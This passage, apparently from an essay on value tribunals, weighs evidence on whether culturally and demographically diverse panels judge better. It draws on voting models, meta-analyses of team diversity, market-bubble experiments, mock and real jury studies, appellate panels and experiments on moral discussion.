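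Judges from different cultures can also lose their independence by deferring to a leader. In one standard model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into correlations between votes. If each of the other judges copied the presiding judge half the time, and all were equally competent, the votes of any two followers would have a correlation of 0.25, whatever the judges' cultures.

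Judges may still do better to discuss a case before they vote, because discussion can correct a fault in voting itself. Suppose nine judges are deciding whether to ban smacking. Five have read only the same report, which weakly favours a ban. Each of the other four knows of a different study against a ban, and each study is twice as strong as the report. The evidence against the ban is eight times as strong as the evidence for it, yet the panel votes five to four in favour, because the vote in effect counts the report five times and each study once.

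Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call this "overcounting widespread evidence". They simulated groups of nine people who each had some of five pieces of evidence. Discussion always made the majority more accurate when everybody shared a good deal, took part on equal terms and treated all the evidence alike. But they found five types of discussion that made the majority less accurate, by spreading some evidence more widely than the rest. Discussion could not make a group more accurate than the evidence allowed. At the noise level they used, somebody who had all five pieces would have been right only 87% of the time.

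The judges on a diverse panel should therefore tell each other what they know. If the four judges keep quiet about their studies, the panel gains very little from having them.

### How many votes exclusion should take

A tribunal can protect people from false exclusion by requiring more than a simple majority to exclude a practice. Suppose again that nine independent judges are each right 60% of the time, whether or not the practice is abhorrent. If exclusion takes five votes, they exclude a tolerable practice 27% of the time. Requiring seven votes reduces this to 2.5%, but it also raises the chance that they tolerate an abhorrent practice from 27% to 77%.

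The number of votes to require for exclusion depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that before the vote the practice is as likely to be abhorrent as not. Each vote to exclude then multiplies the odds of abhorrence by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each vote to tolerate divides them by 1.5. The chance that the practice is abhorrent is therefore 60% after a five-to-four vote to exclude, 77% after six to three, and 88% after seven to two.

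By the rule given earlier, the worse a false exclusion is compared with a false toleration, the higher the chance that a practice is abhorrent must be before a tribunal should exclude it. If the errors are equally bad, five of the nine votes are enough. If a false exclusion is five times as bad, the chance must be above 83%, so exclusion should take seven votes. If a false toleration is nine times as bad, the chance need only be above 10%, so two votes are enough, because they leave a 12% chance. Few people would want a tribunal to ban a custom by two votes to seven. They may doubt that the judges are so unreliable, or that false toleration is nine times as bad.

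A high threshold is also much safer with a diverse bench. The table compares the three benches from the earlier example. Every judge is right 60% of the time, and the benches differ only in how strongly the judges' errors are correlated.

| Bench of nine | Correct exclusion, five votes | False exclusion, five votes | Correct exclusion, seven votes | False exclusion, seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
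| One culture | 66% | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| Three cultures | 69% | 31% | 30% | 7% |
| Fully independent | 73% | 27% | 23% | 2.5% |

Requiring seven votes does little to prevent false exclusions by a bench drawn from one culture, because its judges tend to make the same mistakes. With three cultures, false exclusions fall from 31% to 7%. If we know only that at least seven judges voted to exclude, the odds that they are right are about two to one if they come from one culture, four to one if they come from three, and nine to one if they are fully independent. Diversity helps more here than under simple majority rule, because near-unanimity is stronger evidence when judges seldom make the same mistakes. However, the diverse bench also excludes fewer practices that really are abhorrent.

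Judges might weaken the threshold by voting strategically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror who realises that her vote matters only if the other eight are evenly split, and takes that split into account when she votes. If exclusion takes seven votes, a judge's vote matters only when exactly six of the other eight have voted to exclude. If she trusts them, she could treat those six votes to two as strong evidence and vote to exclude, even if she would have tolerated the practice on her own evidence. If several judges reasoned like this, the seven votes would reflect less independent judgment than they appeared to. Judges who want to express their sincere opinion, or who have to publish their reasons, are less likely to vote this way.

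### When members hold the value on trial

So far we have assumed that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, whether the practice is abhorrent or tolerable. This may be false of a member who holds the value on trial. Someone who is certain that parents have a right to smack will vote to tolerate smacking whatever she hears, so she will be right only if smacking is tolerable. A committed opponent will likewise always vote against it, and will be right only if it is abhorrent.

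The table shows what happens under simple majority rule when such members replace some of nine independent judges who are each right 60% of the time.

| Bench | Correct exclusion | False exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nine open-minded judges | 73% | 27% |
| Seven, and two committed defenders | 42% | 10% |
| Seven, and two committed opponents | 90% | 58% |
| Seven, and one of each | 71% | 29% |

Two defenders in effect raise the threshold, since exclusion then needs five of the other seven votes, while two opponents lower it to three of the seven. Either pair also replaces two judges who respond to the evidence, so the tribunal becomes worse at telling abhorrent practices from tolerable ones. If the tribunal thinks false exclusion especially bad, it would do better to keep nine open-minded judges and require six votes than to include two defenders. Either panel would exclude about 10% of tolerable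 practices, but the open-minded judges would exclude 48% of abhorrent ones, compared with 42% for the panel with two defenders. One defender and one opponent cancel out and in effect leave a panel of seven. Value diversity of this kind therefore doesn't reduce error through voting, although the same members may tell the others things they didn't know.

In theory, a tribunal could weight the votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if voters are independent, the most accurate rule gives more weight to more competent voters and negative weight to anyone who is wrong more often than right. A member who always votes the same way would get no weight. But the tribunal would have to know how competent each member was on moral questions, and a body that officially ignored some of its members, or counted their votes for the opposite side, would have trouble persuading anyone to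 accept its rulings.

People who hold a value sometimes vote against it, and those votes are unusually good evidence. Suppose that a defender of smacking would vote to exclude it 10% of the time if it were abhorrent and 1% of the time if it were tolerable. Her vote to exclude multiplies the odds of abhorrence by ten, which is more than five votes from the open-minded judges would do. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice admitted that his schooling might incline him to accept beatings, so his dissent in Tyrer's case is weaker evidence than his vote against the birch would have been. Simple majority voting gives both kinds of vote equal weight, but later courts can read the judges' reasons and weigh the votes differently.

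A committed member can do even more damage when judges give estimates, because she can choose how far to exaggerate. If the judge who estimated 90 in the first panel reports 300 to make a ban more likely, the average rises from 65 to 135, but the median, or middle estimate, stays at 60. A tribunal that expects some members to exaggerate should use the median, as Galton did with the ox, though this protects it only while those members are a minority.

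## Whether demographically and culturally diverse teams perform better

A culturally mixed bench can only search, estimate or vote better than a uniform one if judges from different backgrounds think differently, or at least make different mistakes. Researchers have rarely measured directly whether they do, but they have compared diverse teams with more uniform ones hundreds of times on tasks with measurable results. If a mix of backgrounds reliably brought useful differences in thinking, the mixed teams should have done noticeably better.

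### The largest review

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, pooled 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for the result it gives. They searched in 13 languages. About a third of the studies came from the United States and a fifth from China. Nearly half concerned management teams.

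They sorted diversity into three categories. Demographic diversity mostly meant gender and age, with race or ethnicity making up only 9% of the results. Job-related diversity mostly meant how long members had been in post and what function they performed. The third category, which they called cognitive diversity, mostly covered level of education and subject of degree, but also personality and values. Hong and Page meant something different by the term, and none of these measures records how a person searches for an answer.

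The table gives the average correlation between each category and team performance, and the range that should contain 80% of the true correlations. The last column uses the average to estimate the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better, if diversity and performance both follow bell curves.

| Diversity | Average correlation | 80% range | Chance the more diverse team does better |
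|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive (as Wallrich and colleagues define it) | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 | 51.3% |

Someone who always bet on the more demographically diverse of two teams would therefore win about 504 bets in 1,000. Demographic diversity accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in performance. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter, and all three averages were clearly below that.

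No single characteristic had a much stronger correlation with performance. The correlations for diversity of nationality and gender were small and positive, while the averages for race or ethnicity, age and personal values were indistinguishable from zero. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that people of different nationalities are more likely to have different bodies of knowledge, while ethnicity and age have more to do with social identity. They attribute the gender result to firms making better use of the available talent when they recruit women as well as men. If so, the benefit of gender diversity comes from ability, and a tribunal could get it by opening its seats to everyone and choosing the best candidates.

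The average for demographic diversity may also be slightly too high. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that only about a third of the significant negative results they expected had been published, though this estimate is very uncertain.

Nearly all of these results are correlations, so they can't establish what diversity causes. A successful firm might find it easier to recruit widely, which would make diversity look more useful than it is. A firm might also diversify because it is in trouble, which would make diversity look less useful. But if diversity had a large effect on most teams, these influences would have to cancel it almost exactly to leave a correlation of 0.014, which is possible but unlikely.

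### Conditions that might help

Wallrich and colleagues expected diversity to help more on complex tasks. Diversity in education, degree subject and job function did, but demographic diversity did not. (They measured complexity by the education or expertise a task required, so professional sport counted as highly complex.) The average correlation between all kinds of diversity and performance was 0.058 in research and development teams and 0.020 in other teams. The correlation was also higher for creative tasks, but again not for demographic diversity.

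A tribunal's work is complex, so these results give some support for a panel that includes a statistician and a social worker, but much less for one whose members differ only in ethnicity or religion.

Demographic diversity also had a somewhat less favourable correlation with performance in countries where people accept large inequalities of power. Wallrich and colleagues take this as a sign that teams need to share authority before different perspectives can emerge. The explanation is plausible, since a junior judge who never contradicts the president of the court adds little. But they compared countries, and had too little information about how individual teams shared authority to test this explanation properly.

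Wallrich and colleagues also had too little information to test several other popular explanations, including whether members feel safe to speak up and whether the organisation values diversity. None of the planned conditions they could test explained as much as 5% of the variation between results. The correlations also did not improve over time. They had expected an improvement because prejudice had declined in many places and organisations had more practice at managing diverse teams.

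### Ratings and results

Earlier meta-analyses had also mostly found averages near zero. In 2012 van Dijk and colleagues pooled 146 studies and found no significant link overall between demographic diversity and performance. They found a small negative correlation (−0.05) between diversity and subjective ratings of performance, such as a manager's opinion of the team. They found no significant link with objective measures, but they had fewer of these and could have missed a small effect.

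Wallrich and colleagues found a similar pattern with more data. When they used only objective measures, the correlation for demographic diversity rose from 0.014 to 0.025 and that for job-related diversity fell from 0.042 to 0.025. They suggest that beliefs about diversity may affect how people perceive a team more than how it performs. For example, a manager who expects engineers and accountants to complement each other and people of different ethnic groups to quarrel may see both things happen.

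This is a problem for evaluating a value tribunal, because the evaluation would depend on somebody's opinion of its rulings. People who believe in diverse tribunals would probably think they ruled well, and people who distrust them would probably think they ruled badly.

In 2010 Stahl and colleagues pooled 108 results on cultural diversity in teams and found an average correlation of −0.02 with performance, which was not significant, and 0.16 with creativity. The correlation with creativity is large for this field, but it means the more diverse of two teams would be the more creative only about 55 times in 100. If the result is right, a culturally mixed tribunal might think of more possible readings of a word like "degrading" than a uniform one would. It would still have to choose between them, and creativity doesn't guarantee a good choice.

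Other reviews found costs. According to Wallrich and colleagues' summary, Bell and colleagues (2011) reported that gender and ethnic diversity were associated with worse performance in real organisations but made no difference in laboratories. Triana and colleagues (2021) found that differences in personality, values and culture had no link with performance but had a correlation of 0.14 with conflict, which fits Hong and Page's caution about identity diversity.

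### The dispute over collective intelligence

Other researchers have studied whether some groups are good at most things, as some people are. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and collective moral judgments. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. According to an OECD summary of the study, a single factor predicted over 40% of the variation in performance. Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence.

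Surprisingly, a group's intelligence was only weakly related to the average intelligence of its members. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared the talking evenly, and if more of the members were women. This looked like evidence that the composition of a group matters more than the ability of its members.

In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the published data and argued that it gave little support to a general factor. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies with 312 people. They found that the members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences in intelligence between groups, and that having more women or taking turns to speak brought no benefit.

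*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a general factor. Woolley was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent check, but it was much larger than any earlier study. Its results partly supported both sides. The best predictor of performance was how well the members worked together, followed by individual skill and the composition of the group. The share of women still predicted performance, because women tended to be more socially perceptive.

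Individual skill therefore matters more than Woolley's first results suggested, and perhaps less than Bates and Gupta's did. The importance of working well together is harder to judge, because skilled people may coordinate more easily, so some of what looks like good teamwork could be individual skill.

Neither side's results are really about diversity. If performance rises with the share of women, the best group would be all women, and so not diverse in sex. If the reason is social perceptiveness, a tribunal could test candidates for that and ignore their sex. Such a test might be worth including, since Hadijatou Mani's judges had to decide whether she had lived contentedly as a wife, and someone good at reading people might have been harder to mislead. But perceiving that a woman is unhappy is a different skill from deciding what the law should tolerate.

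### Price bubbles in mixed markets

The most striking evidence for ethnic diversity comes from an experiment on share prices. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) set up 30 markets with six traders each. They ran some in Southeast Asia, with participants trained in business or finance, and repeated the experiment in North America. In 16 markets, all the traders belonged to the dominant local ethnic group, and in the other 14, at least one came from a minority. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two kinds of market.

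The traders first sat together in a waiting room, where they could see one another. Each then went to a separate cubicle and received all the information needed to work out the shares' true value. In this kind of market, a share's true value is the dividends it can still be expected to pay, so it falls as the rounds run out. Before trading, each participant privately stated what they would pay in ten hypothetical situations. They then traded for real money over ten rounds. They could see every bid, offer and sale on their screens, but not who had made it.

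Prices fitted true values 58% better in the diverse markets. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the difference was about 0.3 in both regions. In the uniform markets, traders were more likely to accept offers above the true value, and prices fell more sharply when the bubbles burst.

In their private answers before trading began, people in the two sorts of market were equally accurate. A gap appeared only once they could watch one another trade. Prices in the diverse markets became more accurate than the earlier answers, while prices in the uniform markets became less accurate. Evan Apfelbaum, one of the researchers, emphasized the second change, saying in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the paper "speaks more to the perils of homogeneity than the virtues of diversity".

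Levine and colleagues think that people trust the decisions of others from their own ethnic group too readily. In an ethnically uniform market, a trader who sees a high price assumes that the buyer had a good reason, and pays a high price too. In a mixed market, the same trader is warier and recalculates the value. Minority traders would then be useful even if they knew nothing special, because their presence changed how everybody behaved.

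If that is right, a tribunal might benefit from identity diversity even if its members all think the same way. A judge on a mixed panel might check a colleague's reasoning when she would have accepted it on a panel of people like herself. This checking would also reduce correlated error, because judges who check for themselves are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

The evidence for that last point is weaker than the evidence on prices. Levine and colleagues measured the errors that traders in a market had in common and described them as significantly higher in uniform markets, but the *p*-value was just under 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

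The finance professor Varma, in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, found the theory persuasive but the experiment unimpressive. His main objection is that the traders in every uniform market came from the dominant ethnic group. Without all-minority markets, we can't tell whether prices improved because the group was mixed or because of something about the minority traders themselves. The minority traders were as accurate as the others beforehand, so they were evidently no better at arithmetic, which answers part of this objection. But they may have been more cautious with money, which would also have held prices down.

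The sample was also small. The statistics Levine and colleagues report imply only about ten markets in North America. By a standard conversion, the overall effect equals a correlation of roughly 0.6, far above the range of most results on diverse teams. Effects that large in small experiments often shrink in replications, and no independent team seems to have published an attempt to replicate this one.

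Similar experiments have replicated poorly. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) retested 17 claims from four well-known studies of this kind, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Only three of the 14 results the original studies reported as significant held up, and the new effects averaged 2.9% of the size of the old ones. *Thar SHE Blows?*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records that Huber and colleagues could not confirm that markets with more women have smaller bubbles.

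None of the 17 claims concerned ethnicity, so this does not refute Levine and colleagues. But it means that one experiment of this sort, however carefully designed, is weak support for a policy on who should sit on a tribunal.

### Does background predict how people think?

The second step of the argument for diverse tribunals is that identity diversity supplies differences in thinking. Research on teams mostly measures who the members are and how well the team did, and relies on theory for how the members' thinking differed. Levine and colleagues did test traders' ability beforehand, but they measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the traders thought differently, because two equally accurate people can make different mistakes.

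A better method would be to ask people for their answers privately before they talk. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), which compares groups of people with groups of language models, did this for the models. Groups that mixed different models began with more varied answers, and the study tested whether this variety explained the effect on the groups' results. Researchers could run the same test with people. If the initial answers from panels drawn from several cultures were no more varied than those from panels drawn from one, the second step would fail for that task.

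Whether demographically and culturally diverse teams perform better probably depends on the question they are given. People from Mali and Norway may well start with different ideas about how households work, but there is less reason to expect them to start with different answers to a card puzzle. For a tribunal, the differences that matter are those about the practices it judges, and general results on work teams are a poor guide to them.

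### Recent tests of diversity and ability

Nobody seems to have run the most obvious experiment, which would compare demographically mixed groups with groups of the highest scorers. Several studies from 2026 address parts of the question, but none varied the members' ethnicity or culture.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* found that when no member began with the right answer, groups improved more if their first answers were more varied. This held for people as well as models, and is what Hong and Page would have predicted. But whether discussion helped or harmed a group depended on whether any member had started with the right answer, and variety only increased the size of the change. In groups of three people, an answer held by only one member was much less likely to survive if all three had started with different answers. A judge who is the only one with the right answer may therefore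 fare worse on a panel where all the members disagree with one another.

In *DeliChess* (2026), people tried chess puzzles alone and then discussed them in groups. Groups whose members differed more in skill, measured by how well they had done alone, gained more from the discussion, with a correlation of about 0.3. Initial disagreement, measured by the variety of moves members had proposed, made no detectable difference.

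That could mean that weaker players listened to stronger ones. A group with one good player and two poor ones has much more room to improve than a group of three good players. The correlation doesn't show that the unequal group ended up with better moves than three good players would have chosen, which is the comparison that matters for choosing a tribunal.

*Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging while whom to follow emerges only* (2026) tested whether groups that search for rewards together benefit from mixing individuals. In three datasets, it found no credible effect of group composition beyond what the members' average characteristics predicted. According to the study, this result may not carry over to problems where people contribute different knowledge, which is the kind of problem a tribunal faces.

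*When Agents Disagree* (2026), an experiment on language models, found that whether a varied group beat an abler one depended on how well the varied group could select the best of its answers. This condition is close to the oracle assumption in Landemore's argument.

### A small average and a wide spread

Diversity could affect how individual teams perform even if its average effect is near zero. If it helped half of all teams and hurt the other half equally, the average would be exactly zero. Wallrich and colleagues think something like this happens, because a diverse team has more knowledge to draw on but also more potential for conflict, and the two roughly balance.

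If the true correlations for demographic diversity follow a bell curve, their figures put roughly 28% of them above 0.1 and roughly 22% below −0.1. For example, one study of US federal agencies linked ethnic diversity to better performance, and another linked it to worse performance. In a field experiment, student teams that started real companies did better if their members' cognitive abilities were more varied, whatever the average ability.

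The data give less support than they seem to for the view that diversity works in the right setting and that a tribunal only has to create that setting. Less than 2% of the variation in results was between one sample of teams and another, while over 90% was between different results, often from the same teams. In the same set of managers, performance might correlate positively with age diversity and negatively with gender diversity, or the managers might do well on one measure of performance and badly on another. Some of the variation therefore reflects what researchers chose to measure, and the conditions they have tested so far explain little of it.

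The setting probably does matter in one respect. Traders make money by doubting one another's prices, so a little mistrust improves a market. But a management team has to agree on a plan and carry it out, and mistrust makes both harder. Levine and colleagues argue similarly that the same friction can prevent herding in a market and cause conflict in a team.

A tribunal does both sorts of work. When nine judges each estimate how many children a ban would protect, they are much like the traders, and it helps if they don't copy one another. When they draft a definition of degrading treatment together, they are more like a management team. A tribunal could try to get the benefit without the drawbacks by collecting private estimates before any discussion. But private estimates would also stop the members of a uniform panel from copying one another, so the mixed panel would lose some of its advantage.

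### What measurable tasks leave out

The people in these studies generally knew what counted as success. Levine and colleagues' traders, for example, all wanted to make money and had instructions for working out what a share was worth, whereas a panel on smacking would have no such instructions.

This limits what we can learn even from the studies of value diversity. Wallrich and colleagues found that teams whose members held different values did about as well as other teams. That is mildly encouraging for a tribunal, since it suggests that people with different values can work together. But a disagreement about parental authority, which managers can have for years without affecting their firm's accounts, would decide the case on a tribunal about smacking.

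The studies also treat team members from the same category as interchangeable. A team scores higher for ethnic diversity if it includes people from more groups, regardless of which groups they are or what the team is working on. On a panel about hereditary slavery, an index of ethnic diversity would count a person of slave descent the same as a member of her ethnic group whose family had owned slaves.

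## How diverse juries, courts and discussion groups judge moral and legal questions

Juries and appeal courts do work much more like a value tribunal's than management teams do. Jurors and judges hear evidence about what people did, apply a rule that leaves room for judgment, and give a binding verdict. Researchers have compared mixed juries and courts with uniform ones, and have also studied small groups arguing about moral dilemmas.

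It is easy to confuse three claims about mixed bodies: that they discuss more of the facts, that they reach different verdicts, and that they reach better verdicts. A jury could go through every fact and still convict an innocent man. A judge who always voted to acquit would change a court's verdicts without improving them. (The arguments from fairness, as Scientific American's *The all-white jury v the diverse* points out, hold even if mixed juries decide no better than others.)

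### Racially mixed mock juries

The psychologist Samuel Sommers ran 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan for *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006). Most participants were on jury duty at the time. Fourteen juries were all white, and fifteen had four white members and two Black members. They all watched a 30-minute summary of a trial in which a Black man was charged with sexually assaulting white victims. Semen and hair from the scene were consistent with his, but neither was a definite match. The juries then had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

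| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of discussion | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts raised, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The mixed juries made about one error for every seven facts they raised, compared with one for every three or four in the all-white juries.

Black jurors raised more issues to do with race, but most of the other differences came from the white jurors, so what the Black jurors knew can't be the whole explanation. White jurors raised an average of 5.3 new facts each and made 0.7 errors in mixed juries, compared with 4.3 facts and 1.2 errors in all-white juries. They were also more willing to discuss racism in mixed juries. Somebody objected that racism was irrelevant in all five of the all-white juries that mentioned it, but in only two of the nine mixed juries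 that did.

White jurors in mixed juries judged the case differently from those in all-white juries even before anyone discussed it. All the jurors had seen the same evidence, but they could also see who else was on their jury. After the video, 51% of white jurors in all-white juries privately favoured a guilty verdict, compared with 34% of white jurors in mixed juries and 23% of Black jurors.

Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors made white jurors more anxious to avoid prejudice, and so more careful, though he acknowledges that the experiment did not test this directly. His explanation resembles the one for the mixed share markets, where traders seemed to take more care because of who the other traders were.

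The study supports the claim about facts. It also tests part of the claim about quality against a real standard, because the researchers could check what jurors said against the video. It offers almost no evidence about verdicts. Sixteen juries acquitted, twelve failed to agree, and only one, which was all white, convicted, so Sommers could not make a meaningful comparison. The difference in the private votes is harder to interpret than the difference in errors, because if the evidence did prove the man guilty, the white jurors in mixed juries were further from the right answer. Sommers warns that people who feel accountable sometimes overcorrect.

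Twenty-nine juries is also a small sample. The researchers who counted the errors could see the jurors' race, although they didn't know what Sommers expected to find. None of the juries was all Black, and all of them judged the same Black defendant, so it is unclear whether a mix of races would help in a case that had nothing to do with race.

Sommers put two Black jurors in each mixed jury because he thought a lone Black juror might keep quiet. On a tribunal with one judge from each of nine countries, every judge might keep quiet for the same reason.

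### Convictions in Florida

Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied the verdicts of real juries in Florida. *Jury Discrimination in Criminal Trials*, an early version of their work, covered every felony trial in Sarasota County between 2004 and 2009. The researchers looked at the jury pool, the citizens from whom jurors are chosen, because comparing mixed juries with all-white ones could be misleading. Lawyers help to choose the jurors and may choose differently in different kinds of case, but whether a particular day's pool includes a Black person is largely due to chance and has little to do with the strength of the case.

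In their larger 2012 study, juries drawn from all-white pools convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, juries convicted 71% of Black defendants and 73% of white defendants.

Mixed pools led to fewer convictions of Black defendants but more convictions of white ones. This reversal is the main evidence of discrimination, because if juries from all-white pools were merely stricter, they would have convicted more defendants of both races.

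The reversal doesn't show which juries were discriminating. According to the early version, the results fit prejudice among white jurors, Black jurors or both. If the cases against Black and white defendants were equally strong, the juries from mixed pools treated them equally and the others did not. But if the cases against Black defendants were stronger, unprejudiced juries would have convicted them at a higher rate, and the nearly equal rates from mixed pools would suggest prejudice. Conviction rates alone can't establish which explanation is right, though most people will find the first easier to believe.

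Equal treatment is still a better standard than most studies of verdicts have. Nearly everyone wants it from a court, and researchers can look for violations without knowing who was guilty. But it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a jury that convicted 72% of defendants by drawing lots would treat both races equally.

### Women and Black judges on appeal panels

Federal appeals in the United States usually go to panels of three judges, so researchers can study whether one judge affects how the other two vote. *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) examined 13 areas of law using matching, a statistical method that compares cases that are alike in other respects. The judge's sex made a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases. In those cases, men were about 10 percentage points less likely than women to find for the person alleging discrimination.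 Men were significantly more likely to find for that person when a woman sat on the panel with them.

The areas where male and female judges showed no consistent difference are just as important for a value tribunal. They include capital punishment, according to a summary by Boyd and Epstein quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does the gender of a judge matter?* (2009). Capital punishment is clearly a moral question, so if women in general had a different moral outlook from men, we would expect it to affect these cases too. Boyd and colleagues think their results fit an explanation based on information, in which female judges know something about sex discrimination that their male colleagues find useful.

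That knowledge might come from experience. *Trailblazers and Those That Followed* tested this by comparing generations of judges, because discrimination was widespread when the earliest women on the federal bench began their careers. Women were more likely than men to side with the plaintiff, but only among judges who had finished law school by the mid-1970s. This fits the argument that a person's relation to a practice matters more than her demographic group. Younger women appointed to a court for this knowledge might not have it.

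Kastellec (2013), in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, found that race had a large effect in affirmative action cases. Black judges were significantly more likely than other judges to support the programmes, and a panel of one Black judge and two non-Black judges was almost certain to uphold them. According to his appendix, Kastellec started with 162 cases decided between 1980 and 2003, rechecked them, and added more.

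One vote out of three can't decide a case, so the other judges must have voted differently. This suggests that a lone member of a tribunal can have influence. But that influence may be limited to the result. *How policy influence varies with race and gender in the US courts* (2021), a study of federal appeals from 2002 to 2012, found that uniform panels, nearly all made up of white men, shaped policy more often than diverse ones did. This may be because judges who compromise on the outcome are less willing to publish an opinion. That would be a serious problem for a value tribunal, because later courts can learn only from published reasons.

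Copus, Hübert and Pellaton, in *Trading Diversity?*, object that the earlier studies covered few cases and judges, and that their designs limit what they can show about causes. Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, uses the data on sex discrimination to argue that researchers should take full advantage of courts' nearly random assignment of judges to appeals. Otherwise, differences between courts may affect the comparison. For instance, if women sat mostly on courts that already favoured plaintiffs, men on those courts might seem to be influenced by them.

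Even if the effects are real, they only concern which side wins, and neither Boyd and colleagues nor Kastellec had a standard for which side should have won. Suppose that 40% of the people who allege sex discrimination deserve to win. If male judges find for 35% of them and female judges for 45%, both groups are off by five percentage points. Gill, Kagan and Marouf (2015) complain that researchers have treated male judges as normal and female judges as the ones whose behaviour needs explaining. Researchers could just as reasonably ask why male judges find for so few plaintiffs.

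The difficulty is greater with affirmative action, where the same votes can be explained in two ways. Supporters of these programmes can say that a Black judge helps the others see an injustice they had missed, while opponents can say that the judge is partial and that the colleagues are giving way.

### National judges at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights mixes nationalities by design. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), the political scientist Erik Voeten examined its judges' dissents to find out whether they were impartial. He found no evidence that cultural or geopolitical bias systematically affected their rulings, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments.

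An early version of the paper, quoted in *China's AB Appointment and Judicial Impartiality* (2007), reported that judges from countries where the courts had little independence were more likely to find against their own governments. Voeten suggested that judges from countries with well-protected courts see an active international court as interfering with arrangements that already work. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice's vote for the British side in Tyrer's case fits that pattern, though a single vote can't establish it.

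Voeten has a partial standard for what makes a ruling better, which is that an impartial judge should not favour a government merely because it is her own. But a bias that all the judges share would not show up in their dissents.

The lack of cultural bias is reassuring about fairness, but it is a problem for the argument that culturally diverse benches judge better. If judges from different cultures voted similarly, they may not have brought the differences in judgment that the argument depends on. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, Voeten found that the court's judges differed mainly in how willing they were to intervene. Neither their legal cultures nor their countries' human rights records explained this difference. A government that wanted to change the court's rulings would therefore do better to consider a candidate's views on intervention than her legal tradition.

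People of slave descent and their former masters might disagree much more than these elite lawyers do.

### Small groups discussing moral dilemmas

Courts apply existing law, but a value tribunal would sometimes have to decide what the law should forbid, and experiments on moral discussion are more relevant to that task. Sommers describes one by Antonio and colleagues (2004), in which white participants discussed child labour or capital punishment in small groups. Those whose group included a Black person working with the researchers later wrote essays with greater "integrative complexity", meaning they recognised more sides of the question and did more to connect them. This is some evidence that racially mixed groups make people think harder about moral questions, though a complex essay can still reach a wrong conclusion, such as that child labour is acceptable.

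Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied differences in moral opinion rather than race. They ran two studies with live audiences in two countries (3,288 and 582 people). Participants rated from 0 to 10 how acceptable they found the action in each of four scenarios, one of which was about ending a pregnancy after 20 weeks. They also rated their confidence. They then discussed each scenario for up to two minutes in groups of three, tried to agree on a rating, and privately rated it again.

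Groups whose members started with views further apart were less likely to agree. Those that agreed often had a highly confident member with a moderate view, whom Navajas and colleagues call a "confident gray", and less confident members with extreme views. The member in the middle had the most influence on the group's rating.

However, the middle member isn't necessarily moderate. In a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the average rating is 6.3, but the middle member's is 9. Across all the debates, the average rating became less extreme about 42% of the time and more extreme about 41% of the time, although the moves towards moderation were larger.

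Navajas and colleagues measured whether people agreed, not whether they were right. A compromise between opposing views might be the wiser answer on smacking, but a compromise can also be wrong. A confident moderate on hereditary slavery, for example, would want masters to treat their slaves better but still keep them. If such a person brought the rest of a panel to agreement, the whole panel would wrongly tolerate slavery.

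Three of the same researchers and two others had earlier run a similar experiment with numerical estimates. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2018), thousands of people answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of a few groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's individual answers. The researchers could measure accuracy because they could check estimates against the correct figures, but they had no equivalent figure for the acceptability of an abortion.

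Groups can also agree on a judgment that their members don't hold. In a 2022 study by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, groups of four or five people judged whether someone could break a moral rule to benefit more people, as in the trolley problem. Participants judged the dilemmas privately, then together, and then privately again. The joint judgments were more utilitarian, meaning that groups more often approved of breaking the rule, but discussion didn't change what members thought privately. According to the highlights quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), people consented to a judgment they "did not necessarily buy into personally".

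Groups were also less stressed than individuals after judging the dilemmas. Deciding together may help people think calmly about a terrible choice, or it may make the choice too easy. A utilitarian would probably say the groups judged better, while someone who thinks it wrong to push a person in front of a trolley would say they judged worse.

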